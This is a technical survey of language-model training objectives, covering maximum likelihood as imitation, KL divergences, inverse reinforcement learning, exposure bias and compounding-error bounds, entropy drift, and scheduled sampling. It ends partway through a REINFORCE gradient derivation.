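# Sequence-level distribution matching and inverse reinforcement learning for training language models

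## Next-token prediction as imitation of text

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). It writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. Developers train the model mainly on human-written text, adjusting it to give high probability to each token that actually came next. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood estimation (MLE).

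Since the mid-2010s, researchers have looked for training objectives that deal more directly with the text a model produces. Sequence-level distribution matching methods compare whole generated texts with whole real ones and train the model to reduce the difference. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which comes from control and robotics, infers a reward that would explain examples of skilled behaviour. The two overlap because a function that separates real text from generated text can also serve as a reward for writing more realistic text. Both treat next-token prediction as a kind of imitation.

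### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning studies agents that act step by step and collect rewards. Its standard formalism, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, a transition rule that determines how actions change the state, and a reward. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the state. A policy, written π, gives each state a probability distribution over actions, so a language model is a policy. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) gives an example. In the state "The color of the sky", the policy picks "is", and the state becomes "The color of the sky is". The policy then picks "blue." and continues until it picks a special end token, after which the state stops changing.

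The result of appending a token is certain and known in advance, whereas a robot's next position is harder to predict because it depends on friction, wind and whatever else is in the room. Sun observes that a developer can therefore sample continuations, called rollouts, from the current model during training, even when no person is available to grade them. A text corpus shows which token came next but contains no reward, or score, for that token.

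Imitation learning gets by without the score. Its simplest version, behavioural cloning, takes every state the expert visited, treats the expert's action there as the correct label, and fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, show that MLE on text is the same procedure. Write o for the expert, or "oracle", whose text makes up the corpus. Behavioural cloning minimises

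Σₜ E[ loss of π at state sₜ ], with the states sₜ coming from o's own texts.

Now let the loss at a state sₜ be the expected value of log o(w | sₜ) − log π(w | sₜ), where the oracle o supplies the next token w. The −log π term gives the usual language-modelling loss, and the log o term does not depend on the model π. This loss therefore differs from the language-modelling loss by a constant, and both have the same minimiser.

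In language modelling, taking states from the expert's texts is called teacher forcing. Each training prediction conditions on the true preceding tokens, never on the model's own output. This is a large part of why MLE needs so little compute. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, predicts all T positions of a known text in one pass but needs T passes to generate T tokens. Any objective that uses rollouts needs those extra passes. Training without rollouts leads to exposure bias, the mismatch between training on true prefixes and generating from the model's own.

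### Token losses add up to a sequence divergence

It is common to call MLE a "token-level" objective and then to propose a sequence-level one in its place. That is fair as a description of the computation, but it is misleading about the target. Let p be the distribution of real texts and x = (x₁, …, x_T) a whole text. By the chain rule of probability,

log π(x) = Σₜ log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero only when they are identical:

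KL(p‖π) = Σₓ p(x) log [ p(x) / π(x) ].

Splitting the logarithm and substituting the chain rule gives

KL(p‖π) = −H(p) + E over real texts x of [ Σₜ −log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ].

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The remaining term is the sum of the token losses, so minimising those losses minimises KL(p‖π), the divergence between whole-sequence distributions usually called the forward KL. Aboulalaâ also writes this divergence as a sum over positions of the KL between the true and modelled next-token distributions, averaged over real prefixes. Fitting the joint distribution is therefore the same task as fitting all the next-token predictions.

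For the identity to hold, the losses have to be summed over each text. Cundy and Ermon (2023) warn in *SequenceMatch* that dividing each text's loss by its length gives an inconsistent estimator. A "sequence" also may not be a single document. Aboulalaâ describes the usual practice of joining articles into one long stream and cutting it into blocks of, say, 4,096 tokens, so that a long article spans several blocks and short ones share a block.

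MLE already matches sequences. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent p, its optimum is p, and no sequence-level objective has a better one, so working on sequences is not by itself a reason to expect a gain. An alternative can differ from MLE in three ways. It can use another divergence, so that a model unable to fit p exactly makes different mistakes. It can compute the loss on the model's own samples, and so train on prefixes that appear in no corpus. Or it can add structure that plain MLE lacks. For example, Cundy and Ermon give the model a backspace action, and *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) ties the model's probabilities to a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come from a given prefix. Because data and training time are finite, such changes may also help by altering what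 the model learns well short of the optimum.

### Covering the data or staying inside it

KL divergence is not symmetric. The forward KL averages over real texts and is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a text that occurs in the data. The reverse KL, KL(π‖p), averages over the model's texts and is infinite if the model can produce a text that never occurs in the data. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is always finite, is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(π‖m), where m = (p + π)/2.

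If the model can fit p exactly, all three have the same minimum. *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) makes this point for the two KL directions and adds that the difference between them appears when the model is too simple for the data. A very small example shows this.

Suppose that the data contain only two texts, AA and BB, each half the time, and that the model must draw both tokens independently from a single distribution, which gives A the probability q. The model then produces AA with probability q², BB with probability (1 − q)², and AB and BA with probability q(1 − q) each. The divergences below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

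| Model | Share of samples that occur in the data | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 50% | 0.693 | infinite | 0.216 |
| q = 0.75 | 62.5% | 0.981 | infinite | 0.228 |
| q = 1 (always AA) | 100% | infinite | 0.693 | 0.216 |

MLE picks q = 0.5, which gives both real texts some probability, but half of the model's samples are AB or BA, which never occur in the data. The reverse KL is finite only at q = 0 or q = 1, where every sample is valid but the model gives half of the data zero probability. Researchers call the first behaviour mode-covering and the second mode-seeking. A mode is a region where a distribution concentrates.

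The Jensen–Shannon column is more surprising, because the covering and seeking solutions score exactly the same and q = 0.75 scores worse than either. The divergence is therefore not a compromise here, although writers often present it as one, as *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) does with the qualification "in principle". Huszár defines a weighted version that breaks the tie. With three quarters of the weight on the data, the always-AA model scores better, 0.142 to 0.203, and with one quarter the figures swap. Whoever sets the weight is therefore still choosing between losing real texts and writing unreal ones.

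Despite its covering behaviour, the forward KL indirectly penalizes probability outside the data, because probabilities sum to one and whatever the model assigns to AB it cannot assign to AA. Aboulalaâ writes that the forward KL places no penalty there, but this is true only of a direct penalty. If S is the set of texts that can occur in the data, the forward KL is at least −log π(S). At q = 0.5 that bound is −log 0.5 = 0.693, which is the whole divergence. For a fixed excess loss per token, the guarantee weakens as texts get longer. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over a text of 500 tokens, and the bound then guarantees only that at least about 0.7% of samples fall inside S.

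A real language model lets the second token depend on the first, so it would easily fit AA and BB. The toy example stands in for regularities of language that a given network cannot represent or has not yet learned. Collapse may be the easier error for such a network. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that concentrating on a single valid output requires only one favoured token at each position. Even a simple n-gram model can do this, though it may be unable to represent the full distribution over valid outputs.

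The reverse KL is also hard to minimise against a corpus, because the corpus is only a sample from p. Any sentence missing from the sample has probability zero under it, so the reverse KL is infinite for any model that can generate such a sentence. Huszár concludes that the reverse KL is not a practical objective and turns to adversarial training, in which a second network (a discriminator) learns to tell real samples from generated ones and so estimates the quantity that can't be computed directly.

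### Occupancy measures and inverse reinforcement learning

Imitation learning usually compares policies by where they go and what they do there. The occupancy measure records this. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, Cundy and Ermon define it as

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),

the discounted frequency with which the policy reaches prefix s and then writes token a. When the only possible action is to append a token, a given prefix can occur at one time step only, and the sum has a single term. Take γ = 0.9 and the AA/BB data. The pair "prefix A, next token A" has occupancy 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045, and "prefix A, next token B" has zero. The MLE solution splits the same 0.045 evenly between the two pairs. Two policies with the same occupancy measure make the same choices at every prefix they reach, so matching occupancies is another way of matching text.

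Matching occupancy measures can reduce to maximum likelihood estimation (MLE). Sun shows that the forward KL between occupancy measures gives the MLE loss, except that the weight on a token falls as its position in the text increases. Wulfmeier and colleagues write the same divergence (which they label "reverse") as an MLE term plus a term for matching the prefixes that the expert visits. In append-only text, the probability of a prefix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the extra term consists of more log-probabilities of real tokens. Occupancy measures become interesting with another divergence, with rollouts, or with an action such as backspace that can return the model to a prefix it has already left.

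IRL uses the same demonstrations as behavioural cloning, but instead of learning to predict the expert's next action, it looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. The essay *Why do we need RLHF?* describes this as a search over reward functions that finds the optimal policy for each candidate and keeps the candidate whose policy gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. Without further constraints, the problem is badly underdetermined, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Practical methods therefore add further terms, commonly a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices.

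A two-player game connects inverse reinforcement learning to distribution matching. One player looks for a function that gives high values to the expert's state–action pairs and low values to the policy's, and the other adjusts the policy to close the gap. The function acts as a reward that guides these adjustments as long as the two occupancy measures differ, since no function can separate them once they coincide.

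### The stages of training

Developers of current models apply several kinds of training in turn, and only some of it is imitation:

- Pretraining is MLE on a very large and mostly unlabelled body of text.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues with MLE on example responses to prompts.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses and then trains the language model to score well on it.
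- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised into 2026, stresses that SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. The main change is that developers usually leave the prompt tokens out of the loss, so the divergence compares responses given a prompt but not the prompts themselves. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the research institute Ai2, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs, and about ten thousand prompts for RLVR.

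RLHF usually bends the decision process described above. The reward arrives once, for the finished response, and implementations commonly treat the whole response as a single action. The objective is to maximise expected reward minus β times KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is the model before this stage and β sets how strongly to hold the new model near it. Lambert shows that this amounts to minimising a reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), with the target

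π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

Here x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward. SFT and RLHF minimise the same divergence in opposite directions, but between different pairs of distributions. SFT pulls the model towards the example responses, while RLHF pulls it towards its own earlier distribution reweighted by the reward, which need not match the distribution of any text humans have written.

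The words "covering" and "seeking" describe where an objective has its optimum, which reveals less about training than it seems to. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning preserves a model's old abilities better than SFT does, although SFT's mode-covering objective might suggest the opposite. He describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues that separated two possible causes. Training on the model's own samples accounted for the advantage of reinforcement learning, and explicitly lowering the probability of bad outputs made no discernible difference. If this result holds up, whose samples the loss uses matters independently of the choice of divergence.

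### What the text demonstrates

"Faithful" has two meanings in this literature, and they can conflict, so a gain in one is no evidence of a gain in the other. Fidelity to the data means that the distribution of generated text resembles that of real text. Faithfulness to the source means that a particular output says only what its input or the facts support. MLE trains for fidelity. Its loss does not refer to the world, and in Aboulalaâ's phrase high probability means "typical, not correct". If a tenth of the passages on some topic repeat a myth, a model with perfect fidelity repeats it a tenth of the time. A model that always gives the same accurate sentence never repeats the myth, but it has terrible fidelity, for the same reason as the always-AA model. Aboulalaâ also cites a theorem by Kalai and Vempala that a model whose probabilities are calibrated to the data must state falsehoods at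 a rate of roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

Behavioural cloning calls the demonstrator an "expert", but its mathematics holds whoever wrote the corpus. The appeal of imitation, however, depends on the demonstrator being worth imitating. Arora and colleagues say only that the corpus is *assumed* to come from the oracle. Web text comes from many authors, some careful and some not, writing for different purposes. SFT data are more selective, and Sun rates expert demonstrations well above preference labels for quality, but the author of an SFT example need not be a human expert either. The Tülu 3 examples are primarily synthetic, generated by models such as GPT-4o.

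A mixed corpus is no formal problem for MLE, since p is the mixture and the model learns to reproduce good and bad authors in proportion. Mode-seeking objectives would drop some authors but keep the common ones, who are not necessarily the good ones. A mixed corpus is most problematic for IRL, which explains behaviour by a reward that the behaviour optimises. A physicist, an advertiser and an anonymous commenter are not optimising the same thing, so a reward inferred from all of them may describe what is usual in text without describing what any of them was trying to achieve.

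## How errors accumulate in generated text

Exposure bias is usually thought to matter because one bad token gives the model a prefix unlike those in its training corpus, which may make its next prediction worse. More bad tokens may follow, each taking the text further from what the model has learned to continue. Theoretical estimates of the damage range from none to an amount that grows with the square of the text's length, depending on the assumptions. Experimental estimates also differ, but by much less.

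### The quadratic bound and the (1 − ε)ⁿ argument

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the classical analysis of behavioural cloning in 2010. Let ε be the rate at which a policy errs in states that come from the expert's own runs. This rate does not measure how the policy behaves in states the expert never visits, so in the worst case the policy errs at every step after its first mistake. A mistake has probability ε at each of T steps and can lead to errors at up to T steps, so the expected number of errors can be on the order of εT², compared with εT if mistakes stay isolated. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this worst case occurs in a decision process with only three states, so a better proof cannot lower the bound.

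A model with a per-step error rate of ε = 0.01 on real text that generates T = 100 steps would make one mistake on average if mistakes never led to more mistakes. If it never recovered from its first mistake, it would be wrong at about 37 of the 100 steps on average. The bound εT² is 100, which is uninformative because there are only 100 steps. If the model had a one-in-ten chance of returning to a normal prefix at each step after a mistake, the expected number of wrong steps would fall to about 8 and would grow only linearly with the length of the text. The number of errors therefore depends heavily on how often the model recovers, which the error rate on real text does not measure.

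A simpler argument is popular in discussions of language models. If each token is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and one wrong token ruins the text, then a text of n tokens is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this probability is 0.37 at 100 tokens and about 0.00004 at 1,000. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) lists Yann LeCun among the researchers who have speculated that compounding error is a fundamental limitation of next-token prediction.

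The arithmetic is right, but it has little to do with exposure bias. Until the first error, the model's prefix is a real prefix, so the calculation uses only the error rate on real text. The likelihood loss measures exactly this. Suppose for simplicity that there is one correct token at each step, to which the model gives probability 1 − ε. The forward KL over the whole text is then

KL(p‖π) = −n log(1 − ε) = 1.005 nats,

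and exp(−1.005) = 0.37. In this chain, survival equals exp(−KL). A model that loses 63% of its texts pays for it in full during training. The loss looks negligible only after division by the length, when it comes to 0.01 nats per token. Lowering the KL of the whole text to 0.1 nats would raise survival to 90%.

The argument also assumes that the per-token error rate ε is constant. If the model becomes more accurate at each token as the text gets longer, the probability of an error-free text need not fall with length.

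### Guarantees that do not depend on length

Foster and colleagues show that behavioural cloning with the log loss, which is MLE, can have this property. They measure error with the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole texts,

D²(p, π) = Σₓ ( √p(x) − √π(x) )²,

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no text in common. Suppose that a developer has N texts from the expert and picks the maximum-likelihood model from a finite class Π that contains the expert. With probability at least 1 − δ,

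D²(p, π) ≤ 2 log( |Π| / δ ) / N.

The length T does not appear in this bound. If the expert is deterministic, the model's reward falls short of the expert's by at most 4R·D², where R is the maximum reward for one text. With a million candidate models, 10,000 texts and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 1.5% of R, whether the texts have 100 tokens or 10,000.

This fits with the (1 − ε)ⁿ argument. In the chain with one correct token per step, D² is approximately εT when εT is small, so a bound on D² also bounds εT. For a fixed number of texts, the guaranteed per-token error rate falls as the texts get longer, because longer texts contain more predictions to learn from and the log loss sums over all of them.

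The proof avoids a bound that grows quadratically in T by using the probability that the expert and the model disagree at least once in a text, rather than counting steps as Ross and Bagnell do. This probability is the same whether the prefixes come from the expert or from the model, because the two share a prefix until they first disagree. The proof can therefore switch from real prefixes to generated ones without the extra factor of T that the classical argument introduces at this point.

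Not all of the guarantee's conditions suit language. R must not grow with the text's length, T. This holds when a finished text gets one score, but a reward at every token makes R proportional to T, so the bound grows linearly with length. The policy class Π must also share parameters across positions, as transformers do, because otherwise log|Π| grows with T.

Human writers are not deterministic. For a stochastic expert, the main term of the bound becomes √(6σ²D²), where σ² measures how much the expert's reward varies through its own random choices. The error then shrinks with 1/√N, much more slowly than with 1/N. With a reward at every token, some problems need a number of texts proportional to T². Foster and colleagues prove that this holds even for online algorithms, which can ask the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches.

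This last result weakens a common reason for leaving MLE, since no online method improves on MLE's dependence on length across all classes that contain the expert and share parameters. Letting the model act during training may still help for other reasons. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. An online learner can ignore the first action and learn the correction from a few episodes, whereas an offline learner never sees the mistakes and so has to master the hard action.

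Their experiments gave mixed results. The gap between imitator and expert did not grow in a simulated walking task or an Atari game as the number of steps rose from 50 to 500. It grew slightly in a simple driving task, and more in the one experiment on generated sequences, in which a small transformer had to close a string of three kinds of bracket in the right order. Foster and colleagues argue that in these last two tasks a greater length also requires a more complex expert. A measure based on the size of the expert's weights rises with length in both, and much more for the brackets. Their explanation is plausible, but the measure is only a proxy for the difficulty of learning, and it is a little uncomfortable that the clearest exception is the task most like writing.

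### When no available model fits the data

All of this assumes that some model in the class reproduces p exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues study misspecification, where no model does. A variant of the earlier AA/BB example shows the problem. Suppose each text has 100 tokens, 99% of texts are all A and 1% are all B, and the model draws each token independently, with probability q of drawing B.

| Model | Share of samples that occur in the data | Squared Hellinger distance | Forward KL (nats) |
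|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 100% | 0.010 | infinite |
| q = 0.0001 | 99.0% | 0.020 | 9.16 |
| q = 0.01 (MLE) | 36.6% | 0.796 | 5.54 |

MLE matches the overall frequency of B, which is 1%. As a result, nearly two thirds of its samples mix A and B, which no text in the data does. The class contains a far better generator, q = 0, whose squared Hellinger distance from the data distribution is about 80 times smaller. As the texts get longer, this distance stays at 0.010 for q = 0 but approaches its maximum of 2 for MLE. However, q = 0 never writes an all-B text. Hellinger distance penalizes this only slightly, but anyone who needs the rare texts may not consider q = 0 better.

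Rohatgi and colleagues ask for a guarantee of the form

D²(p, π) ≤ C · (the smallest D² in the class) + (a sampling error that vanishes with more data).

If the class contains p, the first term is zero and C is irrelevant. Under misspecification, C measures how much worse the learned model can be than the best one available. For the log loss, C grows at least in proportion to T, even when every model in the class has well-behaved probabilities, and in pathological cases it is infinite. Changing the per-token loss does not help much. The paper proves that any method that minimises a sum of such losses can face a C proportional to T, which it calls the next-token prediction barrier.

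The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, gets past the barrier without rollouts. It compares candidate models through the ratio of the probabilities they give to each whole text, and it passes this ratio through a bounded function so that no single text can dominate the way the all-B texts do above. Its C is a constant. However, it has to solve a min-max problem over the model class, with a product of T ratios for every text, and Rohatgi and colleagues consider it impractical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they show that no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant C for a simplified class of linear models. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, more computation can still reduce C modestly, from T to about T/K for any fixed K.

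The barrier theorem is weaker than it may sound, because its proof uses a class with no shared parameters, in which the best model's squared distance is 2⁻ᵀ. Multiplying such a small number by T hardly matters, and the authors say that a stronger construction would be interesting. Their separate result for the log loss avoids this problem. There, as in the table, the best model can have a modest error while MLE's error grows with T until it is about as large as it can be. Neither result gives an estimate of how misspecified a large transformer trained on web text is, so experiments are needed to determine the size of the effect.

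### Real prefixes against generated ones

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. If generated prefixes are the problem, giving the model real prefixes should make its continuations much better, and the advantage should grow with the length of the prefix. The researchers trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it a 20-token context from an article, followed by 20 to 60 more tokens from either the same article or the model itself. The model then wrote another 20 tokens, sampled from its full distribution because truncated sampling could hide the problem.

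Real prefixes improved quality and diversity scores by around 1% or less over generated ones, and the gap did not widen in a way that suggests errors accumulate. Prefixes of 80 and 100 tokens gave very similar results. For comparison, shuffling the words of a real prefix lowered scores by 6% at 20 tokens and 10% at 60. Human raters, scoring quality from 0 to 5, gave continuations 3.61 after 60-token real prefixes and 3.59 after generated ones. Their ratings for consistency with the context differed by about 3%, again with no clear trend.

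Scores based on matching short word sequences may miss a lot, so He and colleagues also built a setting in which they knew the true distribution. One transformer generated the data and a smaller one learned from its samples, so they could compare the two models' next-word distributions directly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 1% to 3% higher on the small model's own prefixes than on the large model's, with no upward trend. Shuffled prefixes raised it by almost 90%. The effect of shuffling faded as the model kept writing. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it counteracts exposure bias.

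Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters), using a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for the oracle. GPT-2 generated texts of up to 512 tokens from 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each. The team added up the KL divergence between the oracle's and GPT-2's next-token distributions along these texts and compared it with the total expected from the error on real prefixes. The excess error is the percentage by which the first total exceeds the second.

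| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 beams | 70% | 0.81 |
| Greedy (always the likeliest token) | 61% | 0.90 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.94 | 49% | 0.22 |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39% | 0.19 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 100 | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

Arora and colleagues describe the accumulated error as growing near-quadratically with length. It does grow faster than the length, but the 39% figure means that the average error per token is only 1.39 times as large on generated prefixes as on real ones. In the classical worst case, that factor could be in the hundreds. The experiment is equally good evidence that some error accumulates and that the accumulation is far from the worst case.

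Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token on real text, does not capture this accumulation. Log perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the per-step error on real prefixes but only at 0.40 with the average error on generated ones. This is compatible with the claim that the likelihood loss reflects the (1 − ε)ⁿ problem, because the loss determines how likely a first error is, while they measured what happens after it. If the KL divergence for the whole text is small, few texts contain an error, so what follows one matters little. If it is several nats, the loss constrains what follows an error very little.

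Differences in decoding explain only part of the disagreement between the two studies. Greedy and beam search, which He and colleagues did not test, produced the most striking failures. But GPT-2 still had 39% excess error at temperature 1, the same kind of sampling that He and colleagues used.

Length probably matters more. If excess error grows linearly to 39% over about 460 generated tokens, it is only about 5% after 60. He et al. measured less than that and found no growth, but they stopped before the lengths at which Arora et al. found large effects. The two results therefore disagree much less than their headline conclusions suggest.

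The experiments also use different references. The small model in He and colleagues' synthetic test was trained on samples from the model used as ground truth. GPT-2 had not been fine-tuned on the Wikipedia articles used to train its oracle, so part of its measured error reflects a difference in domain, which may grow as the text becomes less encyclopaedic. Finally, a few tokens that the model gives far too little probability can raise the KL divergence much more than the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

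In *Generalization in Generation*, Schmidt (2019) notes that MLE on real prefixes can match the training distribution if the model has enough capacity. He concludes that exposure bias is a failure to generalise according to some measure other than likelihood, which researchers usually leave unstated. Test likelihood treats a sensible new sentence and a malformed one alike if neither is in the test set, since both take probability away from the test sentences. People who complain of exposure bias want the model to prefer the sensible one. On this view, methods that train on altered or generated prefixes are regularisers, and their designers should specify what kind of generalisation they want to improve.

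Reducing exposure bias does not necessarily improve text. He et al. tested ScratchGAN, an adversarially trained model, and found that it mostly did better on its own prefixes than on real ones. Its developers nevertheless acknowledged that its text was worse than an MLE baseline's. A model that ignores its prefix has no exposure bias, but its text is incoherent. Arora et al. found that decoding methods with less excess error tend to produce less repetition, but they compared six decoding settings for one model. Decoding affects repetition directly, so this comparison cannot show that accumulated error caused the repetition.

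### Entropy drift over longer texts

Error accumulation can also be measured without an oracle. If a model's distribution equals that of human text, its average uncertainty while generating (its entropy per token) must equal its average loss on human text at the same position. Braverman, Chen and colleagues found in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) that the language models of the time failed this check, because the entropy of both LSTMs (an older recurrent architecture) and transformers rose sharply as they generated more text.

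Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on much larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Each model continued Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. At later positions, the loss on human text was the same or slightly lower, but the entropy of the generated text was higher in every family. For prose, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones.

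Cao and colleagues fitted the mismatch as a power of model size. For prose, the exponent was around 0 in the two older model families and around −0.13 in the two newer ones. For code, it was about −0.2 and −0.35, respectively. With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the mismatch tenfold would take a model ten billion times larger. The newest of these models date from 2024, and Cao and colleagues speculate that newer families improved because of better training data, so the trend may not hold for later models.

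The paper explains the slow progress with a simple model, which assumes that a text goes off course for good once it contains a token that the model saw only once in training. If the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such a token falls as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. In the two prose datasets, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely helps, because there are always new rare items. In the code dataset, α is 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to the measured value. Three datasets are few for such a law, as the paper acknowledges, but the model connects the (1 − ε)ⁿ picture with measurable token frequencies and gives a reason why ε might shrink so slowly.

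Chatbots can give long, coherent answers despite this drift. Cao and colleagues find that instruction tuning, like sampling at a lower temperature, reduces entropy and raises the loss on human text. In some of the largest models, it pushes entropy below the calibrated level. The models become steadier because their output loses some of the variety of human writing. An alternative to MLE can therefore appear to stop errors from accumulating when it has merely made the model less diverse.

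The trade-off may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues describe a procedure that lowers the probability of a token if the text after it is likely to have high entropy. They prove that, if a network can learn to predict this future entropy accurately, the procedure calibrates the model without raising its loss on human text. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, each trained on data from repeated rollouts.

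Entropy also doesn't measure whether a model corrects itself. When a model works through a problem at length, it may write a wrong line and correct it later. This text is a failure under the (1 − ε)ⁿ argument but a success if the reward depends only on the final answer. The wrong line stays in the prefix unless the model has something like Cundy and Ermon's backspace action, but a model can recover without deleting anything if it has learned to continue after a mistake. A corpus of polished text contains few examples of such recoveries.

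### A failure before any drift

Some errors that people attribute to compounding begin at the first token. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrate this with a path-finding task in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. The prompt lists, in scrambled order, the connections of a star-shaped graph whose arms lead out from a start node. It also names the node at the end of one arm, and the model has to write the path from the start to that node.

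Choosing the arm is the only hard decision, because the model has to trace the path back from the goal. Every later node is easy under teacher forcing, because the training prefix already contains the correct previous node and the model can look up what connects to it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its audience. Once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting the later nodes no longer helps it learn to plan. The first node alone provides too little signal to learn the search, so the model fails even on new graphs of the same kind as those in training.

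With five arms, a model that has learned only the shortcut picks the first node at random, so it reaches the goal one time in five. Drift does not cause the error, which occurs when the prefix is still just the prompt. The failure again appears in the likelihood loss, as an extra log 5 = 1.61 nats at the first node, which matches the success rate of exp(−1.61) = 0.2. Averaged over a path of ten nodes, this is 0.16 nats per token, which is easy to overlook. A model that planned correctly would have a lower loss, so the objective has the right optimum, but training does not find it. This differs from the misspecified case, in which MLE finds its optimum but that optimum is a poor generator.

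Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this explanation by removing the shortcut. They used "teacherless" training, in which the model has to predict the whole path without seeing any of its earlier nodes. Some models could then learn the task, which supports the explanation. The method is less convincing as a fix, because *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up study, notes that it did not work consistently. Training on the model's own rollouts is not an obvious fix either, because a rollout that starts down the wrong arm helps only if something scores the finished path and the model sometimes guesses the right arm.

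## Training against a fixed score for whole sequences

The first remedies for exposure bias, from 2015 and 2016, use altered or generated text in training. Scheduled sampling mixes the model's own tokens into the training prefix but keeps the next-token loss. Other methods score whole outputs against a human reference, usually with an existing evaluation metric. Nearly all of this work is on tasks with an input and a reference output, such as translation, summarisation and image captioning.

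### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, go through each reference text from left to right and repeat three steps:

1. The model predicts the next token from the current prefix, with the usual MLE loss on the true token.
2. The algorithm flips a coin. With probability ε it appends the true token to the prefix, and otherwise it appends a token drawn from the model's prediction.
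3. The algorithm moves to the next position, where the target is again the reference token, whatever the prefix now contains.

Training starts with ε = 1, which is teacher forcing. A schedule then lowers ε, so the model receives more of its own tokens as input as it improves.

On an image-captioning benchmark, this raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6. BLEU measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. Replacing true tokens with uniformly random ones gave 29.2, so some of the gain probably came from noise in the prefix rather than from the model's own mistakes. Always using the model's own tokens gave only 11.2.

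The third step is the weak point. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, give an example where the reference text is "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the next position is still "walk", so the loss rewards it for writing "I took a walk walk".

Huszár shows that this changes the optimum. For texts of two tokens, the objective with unlimited data is

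KL(p₁‖π₁) + ε E over z from p₁ of KL( p(x₂ | z) ‖ π(x₂ | z) ) + (1 − ε) E over z from π₁ of KL( p₂ ‖ π(x₂ | z) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the distributions of the first and second tokens taken separately. The last term contains p₂ because a sampled first token has no connection with the reference that supplies the second. The best prediction after a sampled token is therefore the overall frequency of second tokens. At ε = 0 the whole objective has its minimum at p₁ × p₂, a model that ignores its prefix.

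In the earlier data, AA and BB each occur half the time. If the network can represent this distribution exactly, the optimal model under MLE never produces AB or BA. Under scheduled sampling, the optimal model follows A with A with probability (1 + ε)/2, so AB and BA together make up a quarter of its samples at ε = 0.5 and half at ε = 0.

Scheduled sampling nevertheless contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. Huszár speculates that training stopped before the model reached the bad optimum. The method also gives up the main computational advantage of teacher forcing. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) explains that each token of the mixed prefix depends on the tokens before it, so the algorithm has to run one position at a time.

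### The REINFORCE gradient

A score for the finished text avoids the problem of misaligned targets. Let r(y) be the score of an output y for a prompt x. The expected score is

J = Σ_y π(y | x) r(y).

The score of a given text does not depend on the model's parameters, so only π needs differentiating. Since ∇π = π ∇log π,

∇J = Σ_y r(y) ∇π(y | x) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(y) ∇log π(y | x) = E over y from π of [ r(y) ∇log π(y | x) ].

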